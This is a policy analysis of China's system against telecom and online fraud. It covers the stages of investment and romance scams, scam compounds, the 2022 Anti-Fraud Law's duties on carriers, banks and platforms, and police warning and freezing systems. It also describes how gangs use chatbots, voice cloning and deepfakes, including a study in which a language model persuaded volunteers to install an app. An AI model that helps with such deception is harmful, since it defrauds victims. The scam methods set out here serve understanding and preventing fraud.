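# China's Anti-Telecom-Fraud System as a Model for Governing AI-Enabled Deception

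## Telecom fraud in China and how AI changes it

In Chinese law, telecom and online fraud means taking someone's money by deceiving them remotely, over the phone or the internet. Since 2021 China has run a national system against it under its police ministry, the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry's National Anti-Fraud Center collects intelligence on fraud, warns people who seem to be in the middle of a scam and arranges emergency stops on payments. Since 1 December 2022 the Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law (the Anti-Fraud Law) has also placed duties on intermediaries, the companies whose services a fraudster must use to reach or rob a victim: phone carriers, banks, payment firms and internet platforms.

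Telecom fraud in China is a broader offence than its English name suggests. Article 2 of the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Anti-Telecom and Online Fraud Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022) covers the taking of property by fraud with telecom and network technology, through "remote, non-contact, or other methods". Yuan, Wang and colleagues note in *ImmuniFraug* (2026) that this includes fraud through messaging apps, social media, shopping sites, investment apps and screen-sharing tools as well as voice calls. Its core feature is that the fraudster and the victim need never meet. By contrast, Yan's *Scams in modern societies* (2020) describes an older, face-to-face kind of swindle, in which accomplices posing as passengers in a shared taxi pressure a woman into giving up her bank card and PIN.

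### An investment scam, stage by stage

The Fujian Provincial Department of Finance's *电信网络诈骗典型案例* (2026), a digest of typical fraud cases for officials, includes the trial of a ringleader surnamed Yu and 13 others. From bases abroad, Yu's gang persuaded people in China to trade gold on a platform where no trading took place. Within a year, 1,789 victims had lost more than 280 million yuan, an average of about 157,000 yuan ($22,000) each.

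A scam of this kind usually starts with a list of names. Dealers in China sell ID numbers, addresses and phone numbers that leak from businesses and even government agencies. One dealer offered a reporter from *Caixin* magazine the contact details of university professors and elderly citizens, according to Sixth Tone's *China's War on Rampant Telecom Scams* (2022). Gangs also buy identities for their own use. A social media profile set up with someone's ID cost them $70 to $100, according to *Love, Lies, and Language Models* by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations in Southeast Asia, 115 of them low-level workers.

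The gangs then make first contact. Yu's gang added strangers in bulk on a social platform and sorted them with a fixed script. Other gangs start with a text that appears to have been sent to the wrong number. One Malaysian survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to learn a target's name, age, job, city, family, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, before the team decided whether to continue. Gangs drop people with little money or persistent doubts at this point because the next stage takes a lot of labour.

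That stage is building trust. Yu's gang posed as seasoned investors and steered targets into group chats and live-stream rooms, where they posted fake screenshots of profits and praised a "teacher" whose tips made money. In the romantic version, a single persona courts the victim for weeks or months. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, a trade chosen because most men would not ask much about it. Gressel and colleagues mapped the staffing of one Myanmar operation of about 300 people and found that 87% worked on first contact and trust.

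Victims pay through a fake trading app or website, which the gang can buy ready-made. A Chinese survivor had heard from a team leader that a replica platform, with its source code, cost a little over $200 on the shopping site Taobao. At this stage, senior staff take over from the people who chatted with the victims. Victims see gains on the screen, and the gang often lets them withdraw a small sum, which is very convincing. When they try to take out more, the gang invents fees, freezes their accounts or blames "system errors".

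Criminals were already mass-producing apps before generative AI arrived. *Lifting The Grey Curtain* (Chen, Wu et al., 2021) examined 843 criminal apps that victims had handed to the Chinese authorities, most of them for fake finance or gambling. A quarter were made with app generators, which insert text and pictures into a ready-made template, compared with 5% of ordinary apps. At least 52% spread through social media, bypassing app store checks.

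The last stage is laundering. Money from Yu's victims passed through third-party payment services several times before it reached accounts the platform controlled, and the platform and Yu split it in agreed shares. Many gangs use money mules, who sell, rent or lend out their bank accounts. Chen and colleagues found that 96% of the apps took money through covert brokers known as fourth-party payment services, which bundle many payment channels and use a different recipient account for each request. From the mule accounts, the money often goes into cryptocurrency and then back into ordinary banks.

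### Scam compounds

Much of this work now takes place in scam compounds, which are guarded sites, mostly in Southeast Asia, that house fraud companies and their workers, many of whom cannot leave. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites estimates of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries, with 74% of the compounds in the Mekong region. Some compounds cover more than 500 acres behind barbed wire and contain shops, restaurants and casinos, while others are single apartments or hotels. The headcount is a rough figure from other organisations. The evidence on conditions is firmer because it draws on OHCHR's interviews with 19 survivors and statements from several dozen more. Survivors described confiscated passports, beatings for missed quotas and ransom demands to their families.

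The person who types the messages may also be a victim of a crime. This matters for policy because police often arrest the typists without reaching the owners of the operation.

### From Taiwanese lotteries to the 2022 law

The telecom fraud trade began in Taiwan in the early 1990s. Callers told people that they had won a scratch-card lottery and must pay tax on the prize before collecting it. When the Taiwanese police cracked down, gangs moved to Xiamen, a mainland port a few kilometres from the Taiwanese-held island of Kinmen. The criminologist Lennon Chang explained in Monash University's *China blames Taiwan criminals for surge in telephone scams* (2016) that gangs there could pick up Taiwanese phone signals and call victims in Taiwan while the two police forces were not cooperating. The gangs later turned to victims on the mainland, and they left for third countries when the two sides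 began to cooperate. Fraud arrests in Taiwan rose from 3,200 in 2001 to 31,000 in 2009, then fell to 15,000 by 2014. AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan's Scam Artists Go Global* (2016) links the fall to gangs moving abroad. Criminologists use the term displacement for crime that moves to other places, victims or methods when one option closes, and it recurs throughout the history of telecom fraud in China.

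Telecom fraud on the mainland came to national leaders' attention in 2004, when a retired Beijing professor who had lost 147,000 yuan wrote to them. Fujian province started a campaign two months later, and the Ministry of Public Security took it nationwide that year, but it did not contain the problem. Carriers could sell phone subscriptions without checking identity documents, so police could not trace a number to its user. Yan describes how easily scammers could also open bank accounts under fake or stolen names and empty a victim's savings in one transfer. The scam Yan examines most closely relies mainly on leaked data, a spoofed number and an anonymous account. A caller posing as a bank employee says that the victim's account is under investigation and pretends to connect the victim to a police station, whose real number appears on the phone. The victim then receives a link to a fake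 arrest warrant showing their name and address.

By 2015 the police had publicly named seven regions of China as priorities because so many scammers worked there (Yan, *From Sicilian mafia to Chinese “scam villages”*, 2019). Recorded cases had by then grown about sixfold in four years. The state's main answer was real-name registration, which requires companies to verify the legal identity of whoever holds a phone number, bank account or online account. A government notice, *关于防范和打击电信网络诈骗犯罪的通告* (2016), required carriers to have 96% of phone numbers registered this way by the end of October 2016 and all of them by the end of the year. Carriers had to cut off anyone who failed to register in time, photograph each new customer on the spot, and refuse a new card to anyone who already held five with them.

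Real-name registration of phone cards closed one gap but created a market in other people's names, because gangs now needed cards with real owners. China Daily's *Nation ups ante against telecom fraud* describes a man who posed as an outside instructor at a college and got students to register phone cards. The students then placed two phones side by side on speaker, one connected to the gang overseas and the other to the victim, so that the call came from a local number registered to a real local person.

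Policy after that focused as much on people who let fraudsters use phone and bank accounts in their names as on the callers. In 2019 China's highest court and prosecution office widened the use of an existing offence, aiding cybercrime, and the police opened the 96110 hotline, which officers use to call people they believe a fraudster is targeting. The "Card Breaking Campaign" of 2020 targeted the trade in phone and bank cards. In March 2021 the National Anti-Fraud Center released a smartphone app that warns users and lets them send reports to the police.

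The gangs had meanwhile moved farther away. Franceschini and Li (2023), in *Global China's Dark Side*, trace their move into rented flats and hotel rooms in Cambodia and the Philippines in the late 2000s, and into walled compounds from the mid to late 2010s. When China closed its borders in 2020 and the supply of Chinese workers dried up, the compounds' operators recruited and trapped people from other countries. Chinese local governments pressed their own citizens to come home from northern Myanmar. In Hunan, officials published the names, photographs and addresses of people who had stayed there and threatened to suspend their household registration, bank accounts and phone cards. The officials penalised people for where they were, before any court had found that those people had defrauded anyone.

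The Anti-Fraud Law gathered these measures into one statute. Li Ning, who presented the draft to the legislature in October 2021, explained in the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *关于《中华人民共和国反电信网络诈骗法（草案）》的说明* (2022) that criminal law already dealt with the fraudsters, and that the new law would concentrate on prevention along the chains of information, money, technology and people that every scam depends on. The first draft made companies liable for losses that their serious fault had caused or increased. Some legislators, officials and companies objected that the fraudster is the main wrongdoer, and the second draft only referred to the existing Civil Code. Late in drafting, legislators added a duty to tell people why a company or agency had restricted them and how to appeal. The Standing Committee adopted the law on 2 September 2022.

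### What AI adds

The law's drafters had human callers and template apps in mind. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, the day before the law took effect. Since then, gangs have gained cheap access to synthetic media (text, voice, images or video that AI generates or alters). A deepfake is synthetic media that imitates a real person.

A language model can word every "wrong number" greeting differently, so a filter that looks for identical messages has little to match. The model also removes the language barrier. Workers told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT to write to targets in Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Gangs can buy such functions ready-made. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), an investigation by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that tracks illicit networks, covers two products used in compounds, the 007TG suite and KT Smart Translation, and describes a wider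 market of tools for translation, mass messaging and deepfakes.

AI changes the trust-building stage of a scam most, because that stage is nearly all conversation. Workers paste a victim's messages into a chatbot and get back a reply in the right tone, such as that of an upper-class professional. Some gangs have tried having one worker run several of these conversations at once. Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could do the job alone. For seven days, 22 volunteers texted with two partners they believed were human, one of which was a language model. They reported trusting the model more, and 46% installed an app the model recommended, compared with 18% for the human partner. The study was small, ten of the 32 people who enrolled had dropped out, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners were university staff with six hours' training. Professional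 scammers might well have done better, but the models used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, have also long since been surpassed.

Voice and video help fraudsters convince victims who have doubts. When a wary victim asked for a video call, the gang used to need a stand-in who looked like the persona's photographs. Now a worker can make a short call using software that puts the persona's face over their own. Voice cloning, which copies a person's speech from recordings, lets a caller sound like a relative or a boss. Trend Micro's *Reimagining Fraud Operations* describes "virtual kidnapping", in which a family member seems to plead for help in an AI-generated video. None of this needs special equipment. Yuan and colleagues used Doubao, a Chinese consumer chatbot, to play the fraudster in training exercises for students, with a voice, an avatar and arguments for anyone who hesitated.

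AI helps fraudsters less with fake apps and websites, because they could already buy convincing copies cheaply. AI site builders make copying quicker and remove the need for a seller. Tech Economy's *Hackers using AI-generated websites as attack tools* reports that the security company Kaspersky found attackers using one such builder, Lovable, to imitate crypto wallets and antivirus products. AI changes laundering least, because stolen money still has to land in an account, and real-name rules require that account to belong to somebody, unless a deepfake can pass the face check when a gang opens one remotely.

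It is unclear how much cheaper AI makes deception. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than paying for AI by the message, and that gangs left the final step of taking the money to their most skilled people. The researchers expect gangs to shift towards software as AI prices fall and police raid compounds, which software can run without. The insiders also said that bosses ordered workers to avoid Chinese AI models, for fear of government surveillance, and to reach ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide where a user is connecting from.

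The gangs' move to a foreign supplier can be read as a success for the Chinese approach or as a sign of its limits. They evidently believe that Chinese companies pass information to the police, but they cannot avoid those companies entirely. However fluent the AI, the message has to reach a phone in China and the money has to leave a Chinese bank account, and the 2022 law requires companies to look for fraud at both points. The question is whether duties on intermediaries, backed by police data, can limit deception that AI makes easier.

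## What the 2022 law requires of carriers, banks and platforms

Articles 9 to 26, the core of the Anti-Fraud Law, set out what phone carriers, banks, payment firms and internet platforms must check, monitor, block and report. Few of these duties were new. When Li Ning presented the draft in 2021, he told the National People's Congress Standing Committee that existing rules were scattered and that successful practices and policy documents needed the force of law. The 2016 notice on phone cards was one such document. The law added fines for breaking most of these rules.

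Under Article 6, the police lead anti-fraud work, the regulators of finance, telecoms and the internet each supervise their own industry, and companies are responsible for controlling the risk of fraud on their own services. Every company must set up internal controls and assess the fraud risks of new lines of business. The table below matches the duties in the official English text from the National People's Congress Standing Committee to the stages of a scam.

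| Stage of the scam | Main duties | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Buying names and identities | Companies protect delivery, loan, medical and matchmaking data; nobody may supply personal information for fraud | 25, 29 |
| First contact | Carriers check identities, limit phone cards and block spoofed calls; platforms check who holds an account | 9–14, 21, 22 |
| Building trust | Platforms look for fraud on their services and pass leads to the authorities | 22, 25, 26 |
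| Fake app or website | App and domain-name services check developers, functions and records | 23, 24 |
| Payment | Banks delay or stop suspicious transfers; police freeze funds; police and companies warn victims | 18, 20, 34 |
| Laundering | Banks check account holders, limit accounts and keep a full payment trail; nobody may rent out an account | 15–17, 19, 25, 31 |

The law's duties are most specific at the start of a scam, when the gang needs a phone number, and at the end, when it needs a bank account. They are vaguest in between, when the gang is winning the victim's trust and AI helps it most.

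### Phone carriers

Article 9 requires carriers to register the real identity of every phone user and makes them responsible for the agents who sell their cards. Agents have been a weak point. On 1 August 2026 China Mobile, China Unicom and China Telecom stopped all sales through third-party websites and now sell cards online only through their own apps and sites. Two days later a Beijing News reporter still found cards on sale on Taobao, JD.com and other marketplaces (*运营商叫停网售电话卡 通信资费引关注*, 2026). The reporter also ordered cards on the video app Kuaishou for a fraction of a yuan, and someone then phoned to demand identity card details before shipping.

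Article 10 bans people from taking out more phone cards than state rules allow, but the number is set in older documents, such as the 2016 notice that limited people to five per carrier. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *关于进一步防范和打击通讯信息诈骗工作的实施意见* (2016) ordered carriers to re-check everyone who had already reached that limit. One person could still hold 15 cards across the three largest carriers.

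A carrier may also refuse an "abnormal" application for a card. The law leaves the telecoms regulator to define "abnormal", which gives shops a lot of room. *Do you need a criminal record check* (GMT8 Press, 2025) reports that some customers in Nanchang complained that carriers' shops had asked them for a certificate of no criminal record, proof of employment or bank statements, and in some cases a prepayment of 500 to 1,000 yuan. The provincial regulator responded with a public notice. These complaints come from one city and do not show how common the practice is. Carriers do have an incentive to be strict, because they risk a fine if they give a fraudster a card and risk much less if they turn away an honest customer.

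If a SIM card already in use looks suspicious, Article 11 requires the carrier to verify the owner again, with stricter checks for higher risks. The carrier may limit or suspend the card if the owner fails or does not respond. This works well against cards in stolen or invented names, but it does little against people like the students who relayed calls for gangs, because they were the real owners and could pass any identity check.

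Article 12 covers Internet of Things cards, the SIM cards that connect machines such as meters and vehicle trackers. Carriers must assess the risk of each buyer, restrict what the cards can do and which devices can use them, and suspend cards that are used abnormally. A business that builds the cards into equipment must register the equipment's buyers.

The carriers' most technical duties are in Article 13, which requires them to block and trace calls with spoofed numbers and to show accurately which country an international call comes from. These duties target the scam Yan described, in which the victim's phone displayed the number of a real police station. A carrier can check a call's origin without listening to it, so the duties require little judgement or intrusion.

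Article 14 bans equipment used for mass calling, including devices that hold many phone cards at once, software that fakes a caller's number, systems that switch between batches of accounts, and platforms that receive verification codes in bulk. Carriers and internet companies must detect such equipment, cut it off from the network and report it to the police.

### Banks and payment firms

Banks and payment firms must find out who their customers are when they open an account and for as long as they hold it. For company accounts, they must also identify the beneficial owner, the person who really controls the money. Article 16 limits the number of accounts a person may open and sets up a shared system for counting them across institutions. Article 17 adds checks on business accounts, which gangs can use to pose as legitimate businesses, and requires company registration offices to verify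 applicants' identities.

Article 19 requires the information sent with a transfer to include the name of the merchant that actually supplied the goods and the names and account numbers of the payer and the recipient. An accurate merchant name would expose the covert brokers behind nearly all the apps that Chen and colleagues studied, if the payment firm checks it.

Under Article 18, banks must also monitor accounts and transfers for signs of fraud. When a bank finds something suspicious, it can verify the transaction, check the customer's identity again, delay the payment, or restrict or suspend services. The law sets no sum or score at which a transfer becomes suspicious and leaves that decision to the bank, which may collect the customer's IP address, network card address and payment terminal data to help it decide.

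Article 20 gives the police separate powers to look up money linked to fraud, stop it leaving an account, freeze it and return it. A bank has discretion under Article 18, but it must cooperate when the police order a freeze. Article 20 sets no time limit for a freeze and no standard of evidence, and it leaves the conditions, procedures and remedies to the police ministry and other departments. Article 34 also requires a dissuasion system, in which police and companies contact people who seem to be in the middle of a scam and try to stop them from paying.

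Payment checks have one advantage against AI-enabled fraud, because a bank can look at where the money is going without judging how convincing the fraudster was. But telecom fraud is often authorised payment fraud, in which victims make the payment themselves, using their own phone and usual account. After weeks of persuasion, they may also be prepared for the bank's questions. The clearest warning signs are then on the recipient's side, so the rules on account holders matter as much as those on transfers.

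### Internet platforms

Article 21 requires companies to collect real identity information before they provide internet access, proxy services, domain names, web hosting, cloud services, social media, messaging, online shopping, games, live-streaming or advertising. They must refuse service to anyone who does not supply it. Under Article 22, if the police or the telecoms regulator ask, a platform must check every account registered with a suspect phone card. It may then have to suspend or close the accounts and ban the user from registering again.

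Article 23 addresses fake investment apps. An app needs a licence or an official filing, and any company that packages or distributes apps must verify who the developer is and what the app does. The rule suits apps that gangs make with app generators, but it is harder to apply to apps that spread through social media, outside any app store. For those, police, regulators, carriers and platforms must strengthen monitoring. Article 24 requires domain-name services to check registrations and keep logs so that investigators can trace a chain of redirects to its source.

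Article 25 imposes the broadest duty. Carriers and internet companies must exercise "reasonable care" to spot and deal with customers who use their services to support fraud. The duty covers network services such as hosting and data transmission, promotion such as advertising and search, building and maintaining apps and websites, and payment services. The law does not define reasonable care and refers only to "relevant state regulations". This lets regulators apply the duty to new methods of fraud without new legislation, but companies cannot be sure in advance how much monitoring is enough.

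Article 26 requires internet companies to give the police technical help in collecting evidence. They must also report any sign of fraud they find in their own monitoring, whether of a crime or only a risk, to the police or to the finance, telecoms or internet regulators. The authorities are supposed to tell the companies what they did with the information. In Morrison Foerster's *NPC Standing Committee Enacts Law to Counter Telecoms and Online Fraud* (2022), Paul McKenzie, a partner at the law firm, expected the law to "significantly raise the burden" on carriers and many internet businesses, and described the authorities' new powers as far-reaching.

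### Fines and enforcement against companies

The same penalties apply to carriers (Article 39), banks and payment firms (Article 40), internet companies (Article 41) and breaches of reasonable care (Article 43). The regulator orders the company to fix the problem. In minor cases it also issues a warning, a public criticism or a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. In serious cases the fine is 500,000 to 5 million yuan (about $70,000 to $700,000), and the managers and staff directly responsible are each fined 10,000 to 200,000 yuan. The regulator can also suspend part of the business, close a website or app, or take away the company's licence.

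Even the highest fine is small for a national bank or carrier, so the threat to its licence matters more. The fines depend on what the company failed to do, so a regulator can fine a carrier for poor identity checks without showing that anyone lost money as a result.

Regulators have used these powers, though often alongside older laws. MLex's *Beijing companies fined for anti-fraud, real-name registration violations* (2025) reports that the Beijing Communications Administration fined six companies in July 2025. It fined four of them between 50,000 and 1 million yuan under the Anti-Fraud Law for failures such as not monitoring fraud-related activity. The other two, the retailer Gome and Beijing Bewinner Communications, had broken real-name rules for phone cards. The Anti-Fraud Law also covers these violations, but the regulator fined the two companies 200,000 and 50,000 yuan under the Cybersecurity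 Law. C114通信网's *丽水电信因违反电话用户实名制规定被处以30万元罚款* (2026) reports that the Zhejiang regulator fined China Telecom's Lishui city branch 300,000 yuan in September 2026 for breaking real-name rules.

Banks face much larger fines under the law against money laundering than under the Anti-Fraud Law. Between 11 September and 16 October 2026, China's central bank published 66 penalty notices against 14 financial institutions and 52 individuals. The fines totalled about 65 million yuan, according to 每日经济新闻's *央行一次性挂出26张处罚公示，罚金合计近1000万元* (2026). Postal Savings Bank alone had to pay 17.4 million yuan, more than three times the maximum under the Anti-Fraud Law. Every institution in the October batch, which included the four biggest state banks, had failed to identify customers properly. More than half of the 19 people in that batch worked in retail banking, and their fines ranged from 10,000 to 55,000 yuan.

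These notices show that large banks were still falling short on customer identification, the basic check on which the Anti-Fraud Law also depends. Because the notices concern money laundering, they do not show how many of the accounts were linked to scams. They also suggest why a central bank might prefer to use the anti-money-laundering law, which allows higher fines for much the same failure. The October fines all fell within the limits of the old version of that law, and a tougher version has applied since January 2025.

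A company that ignores an administrative penalty can face criminal prosecution. CCTV News's *拒不履行信息网络安全管理义务致多人被骗 两公司法人获刑* (2026) covers two cases that the police ministry's cybersecurity bureau chose as examples. A company in Yancheng, Jiangsu, rented out servers without checking who the customers were. The police penalized it and ordered it to change, but it did not do so in time. Several people were defrauded, and the police lost evidence in a criminal case. A court gave the company's head, surnamed Lu, a suspended eight-month sentence and a 10,000 yuan fine. In Henan, the head of a company that had repeatedly posted illegal content for a fraud gang received the same suspended sentence and a 3,000 yuan fine. Both cases rest on the Cybersecurity Law and the Criminal Law. Neither fine exceeded the 10,000 yuan minimum that the Anti-Fraud Law sets for a responsible manager in a serious case,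 but the convictions probably matter more than the fines.

Twenty-four carriers, phone makers and internet companies also signed a voluntary anti-fraud pact on 5 December 2026, promising to share information about fraud, warn users and use AI to detect new methods, according to CCTV News's *首个信息通信行业反诈自律公约发布* (2026). The report also gives running totals for the industry ministry's campaigns, which include 2.93 billion blocked calls and texts, 8.36 million domains and web addresses, and 8.23 million internet accounts that companies had checked or acted against. The totals do not show how many of the calls or accounts were legitimate and had been wrongly flagged.

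### Measures against individuals

The law also lets the police take measures against individuals, some of which need no court. Under Article 38, anyone who takes part in telecom fraud or helps with it, but whose conduct falls short of a crime, faces 10 to 15 days in detention. The police also confiscate the proceeds and impose a fine of one to ten times their value. If the person made less than 10,000 yuan or nothing, the fine can be up to 100,000 yuan.

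Local police forces have published scales for applying the article. The Beijing Municipal Public Security Bureau's *反电信网络诈骗行政处罚裁量基准* (2024) places every offence under the article in the most harmful of three grades. An ordinary case brings a fine of up to five times the proceeds. The fine rises to between five and seven times the proceeds in circumstances that include posing as an official, operating from abroad, targeting elderly people or students, and driving a victim to suicide. The heaviest penalty, the full 15 days of detention and a fine of seven to ten times the proceeds, applies to people whose cases reached prosecutors or a court but ended without criminal punishment because the crime was minor. The Chongqing Public Security Bureau (2025) introduced its own revised scale in July 2025.

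The law sets separate penalties for people who supply fraud gangs. Under Article 42, selling personal information to fraudsters, laundering their money or dealing in banned equipment can lead to a fine of up to ten times the proceeds and, in serious cases, up to 15 days in detention. Under Article 44, the same limits apply to people who sell, rent or lend a phone card, bank account or online account. If they made less than 20,000 yuan, the fine can still reach 200,000 yuan. Article 44 is the law's main measure against people who willingly hand over their accounts, whom identity checks cannot catch.

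Under Article 31, once city-level police confirm that a person has traded, rented or lent a card or account, the authorities may enter this in the person's credit record, restrict their cards and accounts, bar them from banking outside a branch, withhold new services and limit their internet access. The same measures can apply to anyone with a criminal conviction for telecom fraud or a related crime. The authorities have restricted more than 20,000 people under rules in force since December 2024, according to the Ministry of Public Security's *公安部公布5起依法联合惩戒电信网络诈骗及其关联违法犯罪典型案例* (2026).

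Article 36 allows two kinds of exit ban. City-level police can stop a person convicted of telecom fraud from leaving China for six months to three years after the sentence ends. The immigration authority can also stop someone without a conviction who is travelling to a region with serious fraud, if officials strongly suspect a connection to it. The article sets no time limit on this second ban. It could save a recruit from captivity in a scam compound, but it could also keep someone from travelling because of their destination and an official's suspicion.

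### Which data rules have a purpose limitation

All of this depends on companies and agencies sharing information about people. The Anti-Fraud Law contains two purpose limitations, which are rules that data collected for one aim may not be used for another. Article 16 allows the information that banks share about customers' accounts and risks to be used only against telecom fraud. Article 18 sets the same limit on the internet addresses, device details and terminal data that banks collect while monitoring suspicious customers, unless the customer agrees to another use.

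Two other articles provide for sharing at least as much information, with no such limit on how recipients may later use it. Article 26 requires internet companies to give leads and risk information to the police and regulators. Article 32 directs the police ministry and the regulators to share fraud data and to cross-check information about suspicious users between sectors.

A bank that notices a customer logging in from an address near a scam compound in Myanmar may not use that address for marketing or credit scoring without the customer's consent. If a messaging service notices a login from the same address and reports it as a fraud risk, Article 26 does not stop the police from keeping the report and using it in an unrelated inquiry.

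Other rules fill part of the gap. Article 5 requires everyone involved to keep personal information confidential, which protects people against leaks but does not stop an agency that lawfully holds the data from reusing it. Article 29 requires companies to follow the Personal Information Protection Law, China's general privacy statute, which requires a clear purpose for handling personal data and allows state agencies to handle only what they need for their legal duties. But police duties extend far beyond fraud, so this limit is much looser than those in Articles 16 and 18. The Anti-Fraud Law also sets no deadline for companies or agencies to delete the data they have collected.

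The penalties make the imbalance worse. Articles 39 to 43 punish companies that fail to monitor or act, or that refuse to pass on a lead. None sets a fine for using account data for the wrong purpose, passing on too much or ignoring an appeal. A cautious company will therefore tend to report and restrict more than it needs to.

The law also promotes a voluntary state service for online identity checks (Article 33). The *国家网络身份认证公共服务管理办法* (2025), rules from the police ministry and five other agencies, took effect in July 2025 and cite the Anti-Fraud Law as one of their legal bases. The service gives each user a code of letters and digits and a matching digital credential, which can prove their identity to a website without showing their name or ID number. If websites hold fewer ID numbers, gangs will have fewer to buy. But a state-run platform takes part in the checks, so the protection depends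 on how the state handles its own records.

### Appeals and compensation

Under Article 32, a company or agency that restricts someone's service as a fraud risk must tell the person why, how to appeal and which documents to supply. This applies to suspended phone cards, suspicious bank transactions and restricted online accounts. The appeal goes to whoever made the decision, who must check it "in a timely manner" and lift the restriction at once if the person is right. There is no deadline in days and no independent body to decide appeals.

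Freezes that the police order under Article 20 are not on that list. Article 48 lets people challenge administrative penalties and compulsory measures through an official review or a lawsuit, and this should cover an administrative freeze. That route may not be open if the police freeze the account as part of a criminal investigation. A bank's own decision to block a customer also does not fit easily into Article 48, because a bank is not a government agency. The customer would have to rely on the bank's appeal process, a complaint to the regulator or a civil claim.

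Article 46 is the main rule on compensating victims. A company that breaks the Anti-Fraud Law and causes someone harm bears civil liability under the Civil Code and other laws. The victim has to identify a company that broke a duty and show that the breach caused the loss. Under automatic repayment, by contrast, a bank refunds a customer who was tricked into paying, even if the bank did nothing wrong.

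This would be difficult for a victim of Yu's gold-trading gang. The money went through third-party payment services several times, so the victim would first have to find out which firms handled it. Those firms hold the records that might show a failure to monitor. A firm could also argue that the victim approved the payment and would have gone ahead whatever the firm did. A regulator's fine might help to prove the breach, but not that the breach caused the loss. Victims can also recover money that the police seize, which Article 34 requires the authorities to return promptly, and people in severe hardship may qualify for assistance, but victims otherwise bear the loss.

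### Whether the law reaches AI

The words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the law. This makes little difference for the fraudster, because the law's definition of telecom fraud leaves the list of methods open. A gang that phones a mother in her son's cloned voice and asks for money is committing telecom fraud, just as it would be if it used an actor.

The companies' duties fit fake-voice calls less well. The carrier's duties concern who owns the number and where the call starts, and a fake voice changes neither. If a mule registered the phone card under their real name, the number is genuine and the carrier has nothing to block under Article 13. The bank may still catch the transfer, since its checks do not depend on the voice.

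Synthetic media does more damage where a company relies on seeing a face. In 2016 the industry ministry required carriers to verify online customers by live video, a sensible safeguard when fraudsters could not easily fake it. Under the Anti-Fraud Law, regulators can punish a bank for failing to perform due diligence. It is less clear that they can punish a bank that carried out the required check and was fooled by a deepfake. The Article 6 duty to assess fraud risks applies to new lines of business, so it does not clearly require the bank to replace an old check that has stopped working.

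The law is harder to apply to companies that provide AI models, because most of the duties fall on "Internet service providers", a term it does not define. The strongest basis for covering them is Article 25, which applies to the making and maintenance of "applications, websites, or other network technologies or products". An AI website builder that produces a fake trading platform fits that description well. A chatbot that writes flattering messages for a fraudster fits only if it counts as a network technology or product, which is arguable. If it does, its provider would have to take reasonable care to spot customers who use it for fraud, and Article 26 would require the provider to report what it found.

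Article 14 bans "other equipment or software" used for telecom fraud, so it could apply to the makers of a face-swapping or mass-messaging tool designed for scam compounds. It would be a stretch to apply it to a general-purpose model whose customers are nearly all honest.

Article 3 makes overseas organisations liable if they provide products or services for others to defraud people in China. A regulator could try to apply this to a foreign chatbot that gangs use, but the wording seems to cover helping with fraud rather than selling a general tool. China would also need a way to enforce any penalty abroad. If a gang downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, no provider is there to monitor or report the conversations.

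Chinese regulators also have other laws for AI services. MLex reported that they used the Cybersecurity Law and the country's rules for generative AI to order changes at a website whose AI chat function had produced banned content. That case did not involve fraud.

The Anti-Fraud Law also covers only fraud aimed at property. A deepfake that damages a reputation or misleads voters falls outside Article 2 unless someone uses it to take money or goods. A draft Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law, *网络犯罪防治法（征求意见稿）* (2026), would extend much of the same structure to online crime in general. The police would lead, and telecom, financial and internet companies would have duties to prevent crime on their services. The draft would also apply to foreign organisations that serve users in China.

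## How warnings, call blocking and payment freezes work

Police and companies carry out much of the Anti-Fraud Law from shared offices. The National Anti-Fraud Center passes alerts to centres run by provincial, city and county police, which contact the people at risk. Shanghai's centre opened in 2016, and by 2023 staff from four carriers and 11 commercial banks worked there beside the police, according to the news weekly 新民周刊 (2023). This arrangement lets one person block an account while another is still trying to phone its owner.

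A recent case in Lanzhou, in north-west China, went through most of the stages. Xinhua's *劝阻快一步，警银联动筑起安全防线* (2026) describes how the city's centre received a high-risk alert about a resident surnamed Zhang, who had sent money to a suspicious account. Fraudsters had already used remote control to move 7 million yuan ($1 million) of Zhang's savings out of fixed-term deposits and transfer away 10,000 yuan. Officers phoned several times, but nobody answered. They got Zhang's three banks to stop payments while they searched for relatives. They finally reached Zhang through a daughter, and an officer told Zhang to remove the SIM card and disconnect from the internet. The police recovered the 10,000 yuan, so Zhang lost nothing. Police choose which cases to publicise, so this case shows the system at its best.

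### Where alerts come from

The Lanzhou alert concerned unusual activity in a bank account. Eighteen banks have staff in the city's anti-fraud centre, and they exchange warnings with the police every day.

Carriers supply other signals. In a company article, *中国移动：科技力量守卫向上向善网络空间* (2026), China Mobile says it combines data on known scam numbers, how they send messages and where they are active. It also uses models to look for more than a hundred kinds of misleading script, such as fake debt collection and parcel notices. The company says it blocked 64 million scam messages in 2025 and has given the police 5.6 million leads on the trade that supplies fraudsters since the start of that year.

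The Shanghai Public Security Bureau's *智慧刑侦实战应用系统* (2026) lists the features the police wanted when they invited bids to upgrade their investigation software. Some may never be built. The police would send known scam web addresses to the telecoms regulator, which would block them and return data on potential victims, presumably people whose phones had tried to reach those addresses. The police would also send lists of suspect accounts to Chinese-owned commercial banks in the city, which would stop payments to those accounts and report back.

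Such lists are weak against new addresses and accounts, which gangs can set up quickly. Beijing police say in Beijing Daily's *北京市警方联动劝阻避免群众损失超30亿元* (2026) that fraud apps change extremely fast and that most fake copies of real platforms run on cloud servers abroad.

### How police grade the risk

Police have far more leads than they can follow up in person. Chongqing's system now flags 400,000 leads a day, up from 100,000 before an upgrade, according to 凤凰网重庆's *守住8亿元潜在被骗资金！重庆今年打掉境内外电诈团伙198个* (2026). In 2023, Shanghai's centre sorted potential victims into low, medium and high risk, and the new software would add an "urgent" grade.

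The police would also use the software to assess residents whom no fraudster had yet approached. Staff would label past victims to train a model, which would repeatedly screen the whole city for people likely to fall for a scam and sort them by the kind of scam. The police would aim publicity at these people. Another model would combine these results with live warnings from banks, carriers and other sources to decide whom officers should contact.

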